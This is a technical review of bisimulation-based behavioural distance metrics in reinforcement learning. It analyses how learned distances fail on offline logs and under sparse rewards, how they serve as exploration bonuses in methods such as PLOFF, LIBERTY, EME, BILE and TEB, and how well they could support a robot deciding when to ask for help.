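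Dadashi and colleagues measure distance to a log using a metric learned from that same log. They prove that their estimates converge if the sampling can draw every pair of state-action pairs, but an agent with such complete data would have no unfamiliar states left to detect. Their training also compares next states paired with random actions, many of which the log may never have recorded in those states. They argue that this is unlikely to make the learned distance diverge, because training minimises a positive quantity, but a distance that doesn't diverge can still be wrong.

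A newer paper, *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026), has a similar condition. It proves that the best encoder under its objective groups situations by exact bisimulation if exact predictions are attainable and the training data cover all histories and actions.

### A perfect fit to the wrong distance

Zang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked why bisimulation methods do well when an agent can keep collecting data but badly when it has only a log. Their analysis uses a construction from the MICo paper that treats each pair of states $(s,t)$ as one state of a larger decision process, where the reward is $|r^\pi(s) - r^\pi(t)|$ and the two states transition independently. The MICo distance between $s$ and $t$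 is the value of the pair in this process, so learning the distance from a log is the same task as estimating a policy's value from one.

It also has the same weakness. Training can't compare the estimate with the true distance, which nobody knows. It can only check whether the estimate agrees with itself one step later, by measuring the mismatch

$$\epsilon(s,t) = \Big| d_\phi(s,t) - |r^\pi(s) - r^\pi(t)| - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[d_\phi(s',t')\big] \Big|$$

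Zang and colleagues prove that the error for any pair is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average mismatch over the pairs that the policy goes on to reach. If the mismatch is zero on all of those pairs, the distance is correct. But the log may not contain all of them, in which case the distance can be wrong even if the mismatch is zero on every recorded pair.

Two recorded steps are enough to show this. One leads from $s$ to $s'$ and the other from $t$ to $t'$, both with reward 0, and the log contains nothing after $s'$ or $t'$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the only condition on the encoder is $d(s,t) = 0.9 \times d(s',t')$.

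| Learned $d(s,t)$ | Learned $d(s',t')$ | Training loss | What happens after the log ends | True $d(s,t)$ | True $d(s',t')$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0 | Neither path ever earns anything | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | The next step from $t'$ is a crash that costs 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The first row adds numbers to Zang and colleagues' example of a spurious distance between familiar states. With a fixed threshold, this kind of error causes false alarms. If the designer instead sets the threshold from the average distance between familiar states, as in the 2014 rule, the error raises the threshold and the robot misses hazards.

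The second row shows the opposite error, which is more dangerous. A robot that had stored $s'$ as familiar would also treat $t'$ as familiar and drive on into the crash. The training loss is zero in both rows, so it reveals neither error.

When outcomes are deterministic, longer recordings reduce the possible error. If both paths continue for $n$ recorded steps and the fit is perfect at each one, an error at the end of the paths is multiplied by $\gamma$ for each step back to the start. The error for the starting pair is therefore at most $\gamma^n$ times the largest distance that the encoder can output or the true metric can reach, whichever is larger. If both limits are 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 steps bring the error below 0.1. But a state that the robot has just reached for the first time has no recorded steps after it, so its distance from another state can be wrong by as much as 10.

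Zang and colleagues also measured the gap in a simulated control task, on samples of 100 to 2,000 transitions from a trained agent. The average squared mismatch was between 0.001 and 0.003, while the average squared error was about 0.28 to 0.29. They used the difference in value between two states as the true distance, because they took these to be equal when everything is deterministic. The two can differ, however, as in the earlier example of two corridors that had equal values but were 1.8 apart. Some of the measured error may therefore be correct distance that the value difference leaves out.

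### What the 2023 remedies change

The first remedy changes how training penalises mismatches. Let $\hat\epsilon$ be the target minus the current estimate, which is positive when the estimate is too low. Ordinary training applies the same penalty, $\hat\epsilon^2$, whether the estimate is too low or too high. Zang and colleagues use an expectile loss, which multiplies this penalty by $\tau$ when the estimate is too low and by $1-\tau$ when it is too high. Setting $\tau$ above 0.5 pushes the estimated distances up.

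Suppose one in ten recorded comparisons of two states gives a target of 1, because the agent took a dangerous action, and the rest give 0. Ordinary training produces an estimate of 0.1, while the expectile loss produces 0.21 with $\tau = 0.7$ and 0.92 with $\tau = 0.99$. In a deterministic problem, as $\tau$ approaches 1, the estimate approaches the largest distance that any recorded actions can produce. This restores some of the original metric's pessimism, which is useful for an agent that asks for help.

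The maximum also introduces a fault, because it may pick a different action in each state. In the running example, K would be at a distance of 0.9 from itself as soon as the log contained both of its actions. And if nobody ever took the dangerous action, every comparison gives 0, so the result is 0 for every $\tau$. Zang and colleagues fairly present the loss as a way to avoid relying on unseen pairs, but it gives the agent no information about those pairs.

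The second remedy is to shrink the target distances to a range the encoder can match. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the targets can reach 100, but SimSR uses cosine distance between vectors, which can't exceed 2. Zang and colleagues rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply reward differences by $1-\gamma$, so that no target exceeds 1. Without this rescaling, the encoder's vectors on a running task had far fewer effective dimensions, a sign that it was losing distinctions between states.

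The rescaled distance is only a loose guide to a state's value, though. Under the paper's bound, an error of $\hat\Delta$ in the distance can shift the estimated value of a state by up to $\hat\Delta/(c_R(1-\gamma))$, where $c_R$ is the weight on rewards. With $c_R = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 allows a shift of up to 100, the entire range of possible values.

They tested both remedies on 12 logs of three simulated walking and running robots, taken from D4RL, a standard collection for offline learning. They trained the encoder first, froze it and then trained a policy on its vectors. Without reward scaling, SimSR failed on almost every log. With scaling it matched TD3+BC, a standard offline method that works on the raw state, and the expectile loss improved it further. SimSR did best with $\tau$ at 0.6, and its performance dropped sharply at 0.7, the value they used for MICo.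 Reward scaling harmed MICo, whose distance has no upper limit, so they gave MICo only the expectile loss.

Visual D4RL replaces the state with camera images. The table adds up the scores on eight logs, each an average of three runs.

| Encoder | Original | With the remedies |
|---|---|---|
| MICo | 2,715 | 3,247 |
| SimSR | 3,507 | 4,099 |
| HOMER (contrasts consecutive images with random pairs) | 3,571 | – |
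| CURL (matches altered copies of the same image) | 3,426 | – |
| One-step inverse dynamics | 3,114 | – |

The paper prints totals of 3,253 and 4,043 for the improved versions, which differ slightly from the sums of its rows. The improved SimSR has the best total, and MICo gained about as much but still scores below CURL. CURL's training never uses the next state, so a missing successor can't directly affect it. These figures are all policy scores, and a policy can improve because the vectors for familiar states are better, even if distances to unfamiliar states remain arbitrary.

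### Collapse

Rewards supply all the differences from which a bisimulation distance grows. If they are rare, the distances can shrink until the encoder maps nearly everything to one vector. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong proved a limit on the largest on-policy distance:

$$\max_{s,t} d_\pi(s,t) \le \frac{c_R}{1-c_T}\, \max_{s,t} |r^\pi(s) - r^\pi(t)|$$

The rewards on the right are those that the current policy earns, so the limit is zero while the policy finds none. They also proved an identity for the average distance, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues, in *BILE* (2025), restate for the usual weights:

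$$\mathbb{E}\big[d_\pi(s,t)\big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|r^\pi(s) - r^\pi(t)|}{1-\gamma}$$

The identity assumes that transitions are deterministic and that the policy has a stationary distribution, meaning that a state drawn from it and that state's successor have the same distribution. The proof averages both sides of the metric's equation over random pairs of states drawn from this distribution. The next pair has the same distribution as the current one, so the average distance equals the average reward difference plus $\gamma$ times the average distance. If transitions are random, the average distance can be smaller but not larger, because the Wasserstein distance matches the next states in the way that minimises the average distance between them.

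Suppose one state in 1,000 gives a reward of 1 and the others give none. Two random states then differ in reward about 0.2% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the average distance is about 0.2, although the distance between two states could in principle reach 100. If the data contain no reward, every distance is 0.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the vectors collapse to a constant when rewards are sparse, but the identity shows only that the average is small. If those 1,000 states form a loop that the robot drives round, two states that are $j$ and $k$ steps before the payment are about $0.99^j + 0.99^k$ apart. The paying state and the one just before it are 1.99 apart, while states 500 and 600 steps before the payment are only 0.009 apart. A perfect encoder would therefore keep states near the reward well separated and map the rest of the building almost to a single point. A trained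 encoder with an error of 0.01 can't tell the remote states apart. The gridworld test of Dadashi and colleagues is consistent with this, because their learned distance merged many of the cells far from the only reward.

Collapse is also hard to detect from the training loss. An encoder that maps every state on the loop to the same vector has a mismatch only when exactly one of the two states being compared gives a reward, so its average squared mismatch is 0.002. Zang and colleagues' trained encoder had losses of similar size, though on a different task.

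Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong proposed three remedies in 2021:

- The norm constraint, the cap on vector length that prevents explosion, is set at half the largest possible distance. A constant encoder satisfies it perfectly.
- An intrinsic reward pays the agent for reaching states where its model predicts the next vector badly. This creates reward differences where the task provides none, and it fades as the model improves.
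- An inverse-dynamics loss works against collapse directly, because one constant vector can't reveal which action the agent took.

The second remedy depends partly on the third. If the vectors have already collapsed, the next vector is trivial to predict, and the intrinsic reward disappears too.

In a pole-balancing task where only 1% of the usual range of angles earned a reward, the bisimulation agent matched SAC with the norm constraint alone. With random numbers added to the input, SAC failed, but the agent with both the constraint and the intrinsic reward still solved the task. In a car-on-a-hill task with noise, every agent without the intrinsic reward scored near zero, and DBC with the intrinsic reward but no norm constraint was unstable and failed. The agent with both succeeded, and adding the inverse-dynamics loss made it faster and steadier.

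When an agent can explore, the intrinsic reward weakens the circularity by sending the agent to places the data lack. With a fixed log, the reward can only shift emphasis among the recorded steps. Later exploration systems also replace missing rewards. BILE uses prediction errors, and *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* uses a noisy reward predictor. These substitutes keep distances above zero but don't make them correct. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that discarding information the agent treats as irrelevant could lead to unsafe decisions in unseen scenarios.

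### What outside information could help?

An alarm can judge F correctly only if something other than the original recordings contributes. The candidates differ in what they bring.

Broader data can add information about how states differ or about what those differences lead to. An image encoder pretrained on varied photographs may well represent wet tiles, but it has no information about how they affect a robot. If a designer trains a bisimulation distance on top of it with dry-floor recordings, the added layers can discard the wetness. Recordings of other robots slipping in other buildings supply the missing information, as long as the floors look alike and the robots fall for the same reasons. Even a large general encoder is not a safe substitute for such data, as Yang and colleagues' satellite test showed.

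**Reward-free objectives** use the same recordings more fully, because every step shows which state follows which, even if no step contains a reward. In *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), a method for planning from images, the loss for predicting rewards fell almost to zero early in training and had very little effect on the vectors, so the method drops rewards and compares only transitions. But without a reward term, the only exact solution to the bisimulation equation is a distance of zero between every pair of states. A separate regulariser, VICReg, must therefore keep the vectors apart by penalising coordinates that barely vary. The size of a distance is then a poor guide to value, and the value bound no longer applies.

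The empowerment-based encoder of Bastankhah and colleagues doesn't need that kind of support against collapse, because it has to identify which skill the agent used. It also became better at ignoring noise when the noise was correlated over time, which can cause problems for prediction-based methods. Both approaches make collapse less likely, but neither provides evidence about wet floors if the agent never drove on one.

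Freed and colleagues add a second network, an adversary, which receives the full history and is trained to predict the next vector better than the current vector allows. If it succeeds, the encoder has discarded useful information, and training pushes the encoder to restore it. This check detects lost information only if that information helps to predict rewards or later vectors in the training data. If those data contain no reward differences, an encoder that always outputs the same vector passes, because the adversary can't improve on a prediction that is already perfect.

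**Encoders that preserve input distance** add no data, but assume that inputs that look different should stay distinguishable after encoding. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed with a constrained classifier how much this can help with images unlike the training data. The constraint conflicts with bisimulation, however, because it requires a positive distance between the wall with the poster and the bare wall, which bisimulation places at distance 0.

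The earlier example of a screen full of static illustrates this conflict. Static put two images of the same corridor about 31 apart, while the box on the floor alone added a distance of about 8.7. An encoder that has to preserve at least a tenth of every input distance must move the vector by at least 0.87 for the box and at least 3.1 for the static. A threshold low enough to guarantee detecting the box would therefore flag every frame. The constraint would probably work better on the features of a general image encoder than on pixels, since those features respond less to static.

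**A second uncertainty estimate** would measure how uncertain the distance itself is. The simplest version trains five encoders from different random starts and uses the largest of their five distances. In the example with two recorded steps, any value fits, so the encoders might well learn different ones, and their disagreement would show that the data do not determine the distance. The method fails when all five make the same mistake, because their agreement would then look like confidence. Encoders trained on dry floors may all ignore the shine, and encoders trained without rewards will all produce distances that tend towards zero.

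A detector trained on other data would make mistakes that are more independent. Adding its alarm would catch F if the detector responds to wet tiles, but would also bring back false alarms such as the one for the poster.

### Testing a learned distance

A designer can at least find out how wrong a learned distance is, and a simulator makes this fairly easy. If the environment and the policy are deterministic, the on-policy distance between two states is the discounted sum of the reward differences along the two runs that start there:

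$$d_\pi(s,t) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, |r_k - \tilde r_k|$$

The designer resets the simulator to each state, runs the policy and adds up the discounted differences in reward at each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, stopping after 1,000 steps leaves out at most about 0.004 of the distance. Zang and colleagues ran their policy for 1,000 steps from each state but compared only the total rewards. Comparing the rewards step by step would have given the true distance from the same runs.

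On a real robot, the value bound can show that a predicted on-policy distance is too small. For example, a predicted distance of 0.1 is too small if the new state turns out to be worth 0.5 less than its nearest familiar state. A distance that satisfies the bound may still be too small, because two very different states can have the same value. When outcomes are random, the test also requires averaging over several runs.

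Other checks are easier to run but weaker. The mean-distance identity can reveal whether learned distances have collapsed or exploded, and in Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's pole-balancing task the distances settled at the predicted ratio to reward differences. A random encoder multiplied by the right constant would also pass this check. Dadashi and colleagues added noise to states and actions and found that their learned distance grew with the amount of noise. Plain Euclidean distance does too, so this result doesn't show whether the learned distance responds to the right changes.

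The choice of test states matters more than the formula. Held-out recordings from the same corridors test for ordinary overfitting, since neither they nor the training recordings include wet floors. Freed and colleagues report that their encoder generalises to distractors absent from its training data, which is the right kind of test for false alarms. To test for missed hazards, a designer can remove one type of hazard from the training data, train the encoder, test it on that hazard, and repeat with the next type. Each round reproduces the robot's problem of encountering a hazard absent from the training data, but the designer already knows which states are hazardous.

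The number of hazard types then limits the conclusion, however many images there are of each type. If the alarm catches all ten types tested, the 95% upper bound on the share of types it misses is about 26%. Even this bound assumes future hazards resemble a random draw from the designer's list, which is unlikely for hazards nobody thought of.

Random audits avoid the list by having the robot ask its supervisor about a small random share of the states scored as familiar, before it acts in them. The answers don't depend on the encoder, so they can reveal hazards that the score misses, and each answer adds a consequence that the data didn't include. If one in 200 of those states is a missed hazard, 100 audits have a 39% chance of finding at least one. If 300 independent audits find none, the rate is probably below 1%, but that estimate covers only the kinds of places where the robot was working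 during the audits.

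## How well do behavioural distances work as bonuses and penalties?

Among agents that learn a behavioural distance, PLOFF comes closest to using it as a novelty score. This offline method, by Dadashi and colleagues, compares each action its policy selects with the nearest state-action pairs in a log and favours actions close to them. Exploration methods instead reward the agent for distance, but several of them measure it from something other than a memory of past states.

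### Staying close to a log

PLOFF assumes that outcomes are deterministic. If action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$ and action $b$ leads from $t$ to $t'$, its pseudometric satisfies

$$d(s,a;t,b) = |r(s,a) - r(t,b)| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_u\big[d(s',u;t',u)\big]$$

where $u$ is a random action, the same in both next states. Two pairs are close if they earn the same reward now and the same random actions afterwards would earn similar rewards from both. Dadashi and colleagues avoid the maximum in the original bisimulation metric because it can be too pessimistic, is hard to estimate for continuous actions and can make training unstable. Averaging has a cost, though. If two next states differ only because one of ten actions costs 1 in the second, the average adds 0.09 to the distance at $\gamma = 0.9$, while a maximum would add 0.9.

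The largest log holds about two million transitions, too many to search at every training step. A second network therefore measures distances between states alone, and PLOFF uses it to list the 50 nearest logged neighbours of each logged state in advance. During training it searches only the state-action pairs on that list. With $d_D(s,a)$ for the distance to the nearest of them and $Q(s,a)$ for the estimated value of the action, the bonus is

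$$b(s,a) = Q(s,a)\, e^{-\beta\, d_D(s,a)}$$

The policy maximises $Q + \alpha b$, and the value estimates include a similar bonus. In the hand-manipulation tasks, the best settings were $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 0.5$. With these settings, a logged action scores 11 times its estimated value, and an action at distance 1 scores about 7 times its estimated value. The policy still chooses the unfamiliar action if its estimated value is more than about 1.6 times that of the logged action. An overestimated value can therefore outweigh the penalty, whereas a deferral threshold would stop the agent regardless of the action's estimated value.

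Dadashi and colleagues ran PLOFF ten times on each of 24 logs, half from simulated walking and running robots and half from a simulated hand. On the usual scale for these logs, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. CQL, a competing method, lowers the estimated values of actions outside the log.

| Method | Locomotion | Hand manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 7.3 | −0.6 |
| Bonus with Euclidean distance | 47.0 | 43.2 |
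| PLOFF, with the learned distance | 48.0 | 45.0 |
| CQL | 52.3 | 40.3 |

Staying close to the log mattered far more than the choice of distance, which made almost no difference. The gaps of 1.0 and 1.8 points between the two distances are well within the reported spread of about 4 to 6 points. PLOFF's whole advantage in hand manipulation comes from one log of an expert moving a ball, on which PLOFF scored 107.0 and the Euclidean version scored 77.3. On the other eleven hand logs, the Euclidean version averaged slightly higher, at 40.0 against 39.4.

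This was an easy test for Euclidean distance, because the states were short lists of numbers describing the robot and its objects, without irrelevant details such as wallpaper or a television. Dadashi and colleagues expect a learned distance to matter more with camera images, but they did not test that. The learned distance did at least reflect the layout of the walls in the gridworld where it merged many states far from the reward.

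The experiment also doesn't test the distance on new states, which is the hardest part of deferral. PLOFF looks up only states from the log during training, so the distance is used to evaluate new actions in recorded states. The finished policy acts without using the distance.

### LIBERTY: distance from the starting state

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Potential-based Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Inverse Dynamic Bisimulation Metric*, introduced LIBERTY, which adds a comparison of actions to the on-policy metric:

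$$d(s,t) = |r^\pi(s) - r^\pi(t)| + \gamma\, W_2(d)\big(P^\pi(s), P^\pi(t)\big) + \gamma\, \|I(s,s') - I(t,t')\|_1$$

Here $W_2$ is the form of the Wasserstein distance that DBC uses, and $I(s,s')$ is the action an inverse-dynamics model infers from the step from $s$ to $s'$. When rewards are missing, differences in action keep the distance between states above zero. But the training loss compares the actions the agent happened to take, so if the robot moves forward on one visit to K and sidesteps on the next, the target distance between K and itself is positive.

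LIBERTY scores each state by its distance from the first state of the episode, $\Phi(s) = d(s, s_0)$, and pays the agent for increasing that distance:

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\, \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

This is potential-based shaping, a technique from 1999. Suppose the red room is at distance 1 from the start, the blue room is at distance 2 and $\gamma = 0.99$. Going from red to blue gives a bonus of 0.98 and going back gives a penalty of 1.01, so the agent gains nothing by pacing between the rooms, whereas RIDE's bonus would reward it for doing so. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$, because the intermediate terms cancel. Such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged if the potential is fixed and the final state is treated suitably.

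It also means that LIBERTY, in effect, compares every state with a single reference state. The thousandth visit to a distant room gets the same bonus as the first, and so do visits to two rooms at opposite ends of a building if they are equally far from the entrance. The nearest-neighbour bonus of Jiang and colleagues would distinguish between the two rooms.

Wang and colleagues tested LIBERTY on six simulated robots whose accumulated rewards arrived only every 10 or 40 steps. It had the best score in 9 of the 12 reported cases. When they removed the action term, leaving a plain bisimulation bonus, it scored below RIDE in 10 of the 12. On a running task with a delay of 10 steps, the full method scored 2,973, RIDE 2,467 and the plain bisimulation version 1,783. With no task reward, LIBERTY covered about 72% of the state space in the same environment and RIDE about 69%. These results support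 combining the metric with the action term, but give little support to using a bisimulation distance on its own.

### EME: distance from the previous state

A year later, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), a team with several of the same authors, reported in *Rethinking Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Effective Metric-Based Exploration Bonus* that LIBERTY often failed. Its average success rates were 0.73 in Robosuite, a simulator of robot arms, 0.00 in MiniGrid and 0.13 in Habitat, which simulates real indoor spaces. The 0.00 is misleading as a summary of MiniGrid, because it matches the paper's detailed result for one task, in which the agent must find a key, while LIBERTY scored 0.93 in an obstructed maze from the same family.

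Their replacement, EME, drops the Wasserstein distance and compares the policies in the two states:

$$d_E(s,t) = |r^\pi(s) - r^\pi(t)| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[d_E(s',t')\big] + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi(t)\big)$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts another. It can separate two states with equal rewards if the agent behaves differently in them. EME then multiplies the distance between consecutive states by the disagreement among several networks that predict rewards:

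$$b_{t+1} = d_E(s_t, s_{t+1}) \cdot \min\big(\max(\zeta, 1),\, M\big)$$

where $\zeta$ is the variance of their predictions and $M$, normally 10, is the largest multiplier allowed. The networks should disagree most in parts of the environment that the agent has rarely visited, so $\zeta$ brings in some information about familiarity that the distance between consecutive states lacks.

The divergence depends on the order of the states. Suppose the policy always moves forward in K but sidesteps 10% of the time in another state. The divergence from K to that state is 0.105, but the divergence in the other direction is infinite because the policy never sidesteps in K. The divergence also violates the triangle inequality. The paper's convergence proof assumes that each round of the calculation turns one pseudometric into another, which is false. If the divergences stay bounded, the rounds still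 converge, but the result need not be a pseudometric. Unlike the direction of a temporal distance, this asymmetry has no useful meaning, so a designer who used $d_E$ for deferral would have to choose an order arbitrarily.

EME's changes loosen the bound on value differences, though the paper criticises LIBERTY's training for doing the same. The average distance between independently drawn next states is at least as large as the average under the best transport plan, and the divergence adds a further amount that the bound doesn't need.

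In its reward term, EME borrows RAP's correction for chance differences in reward, but it estimates each state's reward variance from how much the reward networks' predictions differ. In state D, well-trained networks all predict the right reward for each action, so their predictions match and the correction disappears. With a 10% chance of sidestepping, the average reward difference between two visits to D is then 0.18 again instead of 0.

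EME nevertheless led the comparisons in Robosuite and Habitat. In MiniGrid, it was more robust than most methods in a noisy-TV test where some blocks changed colour at every step. On the key task, the noise cut NovelD's score from 0.93 to 0.00 and RIDE's from 0.93 to 0.81, while EME's stayed at 0.91.

EME's advantage over LIBERTY disappears on the simulated robots with delayed rewards, where each method beat the other in 9 of 18 cases. One of EME's wins depends on a LIBERTY score of 273 on the running task with a 30-step delay. This is probably a misprint, since in its own paper LIBERTY scored 2,619 on that task with a 20-step delay and 2,039 with a 40-step delay. In the same table, three of E3B's six scores with a 10-step delay, and their spreads, are identical to those the LIBERTY paper gives for a different method. The table is therefore a poor basis for fine comparisons.

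### BILE and TEB: filling in for missing rewards

BILE, the 2025 method of Wang and colleagues, replaces missing rewards with the errors of a model that predicts the next state. Writing $e(s)$ for that error and $\alpha$ for its weight, the target distance is

$$d(s,t) = |r^\pi(s) - r^\pi(t)| + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\big(e(s) + e(t)\big) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[d(s',t')\big]$$

The metric adds the errors together rather than comparing them. Suppose the error is 0.1 everywhere, no state earns a reward, $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Then the distance between every pair of states is 1, even between a state and itself. If the model improves and the error falls to 0.01, every distance falls to 0.1. The added term doesn't show which states resemble each other here.

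BILE's bonus is also not a distance. At the start of each episode the agent draws a random vector $z$, and each step then earns

$$b = \big(\phi(s) - \phi(s')\big) \cdot z$$

A step in one direction through the encoder's space gives a positive bonus, and the reverse step gives a negative bonus of equal size. Without discounting, the total bonus depends only on the first and last states of the episode. The policy receives $z$ as an input, so it can learn to move in whichever direction gives a positive bonus. Over many episodes, this sends the agent to different places without any record of where it has been.

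In Habitat, BILE revealed more of the map than any competitor, including EME and LIBERTY. It also led on four Robosuite tasks and four MiniGrid tasks. BILE was worse at picking up and placing an object when the policy could not see the random direction $z$. It also did worse when $z$ had 4 or 8 dimensions than when it had 16 or 32. These last two tests vary $z$, but the main experiments include no version that keeps $z$ and replaces the behavioural encoder with an ordinary one. The nearest comparison is with RLE, which also uses random rewards in an encoder's space but differs from BILE in other ways too.

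*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) introduces TEB, which replaces the observed reward with a random sample from a predicted distribution. Its reward term is

$$\Delta(s,t) = \mathbb{E}\big[|\hat r(s,a) - \hat r(t,b)|\big]$$

where $\hat r$ is a prediction plus Gaussian noise. Two independent samples with the same mean and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ differ by about $1.13\sigma$ on average, so the term stays positive even where nothing earns a reward.

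A positive distance can still be useless for measuring novelty. Suppose the reward noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 throughout an unrewarded building, and the metric weights rewards by 1 and next states by 0.9. The exact solution then puts every pair of states at distance 1.13, including a state paired with itself, so K, a second visit to K and a room on fire would all get the same novelty score. An encoder can't reproduce these distances, because it puts each state at distance zero from itself, and in 50 dimensions at most 51 points can all be equally far apart.

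Two features of TEB partly answer this objection. First, TEB learns the noise level, which may be higher in unfamiliar places and would then put them farther from everything else. Second, its predictor learns the total discounted reward over several steps, so states shortly before a reward can differ even if their immediate rewards are all zero. The second feature adds information about the task, but only where the data contain a reward.

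The paper says that using the metric directly as a bonus "does not reliably reflect meaningful novelty". TEB therefore averages the predicted next vectors and rewards in each training batch and scores a state by its distance from that average. As in LIBERTY, the agent earns a bonus for moving farther from the reference point. But the average does not record which states the agent has visited. If a robot has spent half its time at each end of a corridor, its average position is the middle. The middle then gets the lowest score, although the robot has never stopped there, and the two familiar ends get the highest.

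The proof that TEB's bonus leaves the best policy unchanged assumes a potential that depends only on the state. In practice, TEB's potential also depends on the action, a random reward sample and the current batch, so the guarantee covers only an idealised version of the bonus.

In six robot-arm tasks with camera images and rare rewards, TEB's best success rates averaged 94%, compared with 72% for RAP and 71% for ICM, the curiosity-based agent from 2017. ICM's average is low mainly because it never succeeded at one task, pushing an object backwards. On the other five tasks, TEB averaged 94% and ICM 85%. Each result comes from three runs.

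TEB also explored two-dimensional mazes without any reward. In one square maze it covered 87% of the cells, against 71% for CeSD, a method that learns a varied set of skills. In a maze with a bottleneck, TEB covered 47% and CeSD 46%. These results are weak evidence for a behavioural distance, because the agent received its coordinates directly and TEB didn't train a bisimulation encoder. With no rewards to predict, the reward term contains only noise and prediction error. The rest is essentially a generic distance between the predicted next position and the average position.

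### Comparing whole trajectories

*Temporal Dependency-Aware Trajectory-Level Behavioural Metric for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares whole trajectories instead of single steps. One component identifies the pivotal states in a trajectory, and another estimates the trajectory's return. When a step has no reward, the method can draw on the rest of the sequence. A separate regulariser keeps the representations varied so that they don't collapse. Zhu and colleagues report better exploration than competing methods in procedurally generated environments.

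A trajectory can contain a reward even if nearly all its steps earn nothing, so returns can distinguish more than single rewards can. But if every recorded trajectory earns nothing, the returns are also equal. A robot would also have to judge a trajectory before it ends in order to defer in time, and the dangerous part may still lie ahead.

### Does a large distance mean a large difference in value?

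The papers on LIBERTY, EME, BILE and TEB all use the bound on value differences to justify a bonus based on distance. They argue that a distant state probably has a very different value, so the agent should learn more by visiting it. But the bound allows distant states to have the same value, as D and K do.

Even when the distance reflects a real difference in value, the state may be worse than the reference state. The bound concerns only the size of the difference, so a state worth 0.9 less can earn the same bonus as one worth 0.9 more. Exploring bad states can be useful in a simulator, where the agent learns to avoid them. On a real robot, the same bonus could reward driving off an edge.

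### What the ablations show about the metric

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to measure its contribution. Most ablations in this group test a part other than the bisimulation recursion.

| Method | Distance measured from | Substitute for missing rewards | Most informative ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERTY | The first state of the episode | Differences between inferred actions | Without the action term, it trails RIDE in 10 of 12 cases |
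| EME | The previous state | Differences between policies | With the multiplier fixed at 1, success falls markedly |
| BILE | The previous state, along a random direction | Prediction errors | Hiding the direction from the policy lowers success |
| TEB | A batch average | Noisy predicted rewards | Using true rewards in the metric lowers success on most tasks tested |

On Atari games, EME outscored RIDE and LIBERTY even when Wang and colleagues gave them the same multiplier based on disagreement, which is some evidence for EME's distance. But the comparison tests $d_E$ as a whole, including the divergence between policies. The multiplier's size is also puzzling, because if rewards and predictions lie between 0 and 1, the variance can't exceed 0.25 and the multiplier would always be 1. Fixing it at 1 hurt performance, so the predictions must have varied more widely than that.

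A bonus can depend heavily on memory. Removing the counts of visits within the episode cut RIDE's success rate in Robosuite from 0.52 to 0.05 and NovelD's from 0.55 to 0.11. In MiniGrid and Habitat, both methods' success rates fell to zero.

TEB's tests come closest to separating the effect of the encoder from that of the bonus. On three tasks with three runs each, adding TEB's encoder to ICM and CeSD improved both, but TEB's own bonus still gave the best overall results with that encoder. Removing either the encoder or the bonus lowered performance on every task except closing a box. Using the batch average also worked better than using the starting state, as LIBERTY does, or a random state from the batch. The predictive metric seems to help an encoder learn, and the shaped bonus helps further, but these tests don't show that distance between states measures how unfamiliar they are.

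In the EME experiments, performance fell when Wang and colleagues computed the bonus from the vectors of a compact encoder, either bisimulation or inverse-dynamics. They explain that the vectors of different states became more alike during training, so the bonus quickly shrank towards zero. An alarm with a fixed threshold would stop triggering for the same reason, even though the environment was no safer.

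### Evidence on asking for help

In the experiments with PLOFF, LIBERTY, EME, BILE and TEB, no agent could ask for help or hand over control. The experiments therefore didn't measure how often deferral based on these methods would raise false alarms or miss hazards, and their scores are only indirect evidence of how well it would work.

An exploration bonus only has to push the agent towards useful places often enough over many thousands of steps, so a wrong bonus at one step usually does little harm. If all distances are too small, a designer can also increase the bonus's weight, but an alarm with a fixed threshold would not go off.

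PLOFF's experiments are more relevant because they use distance to encourage caution, but Euclidean distance did almost as well there. Some of its environments, such as the simulated hopper and walker, would also suit a direct test because episodes normally end when the robot falls. Researchers could freeze the trained policy, change the floor's friction or push the robot, and record the distance to the nearest logged state-action pair at every step. A distance above a set threshold would raise an alarm, which would count as correct if the robot fell within the next 20 steps and as false otherwise. They could then apply Euclidean distance to the same runs, with its threshold set to give the same number of alarms on ordinary runs.

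The test would also need a random alarm for comparison. An alarm that went off independently on 5% of steps would catch about 64% of falls within a 20-step window, so a behavioural distance with the same alarm rate would have to catch considerably more.
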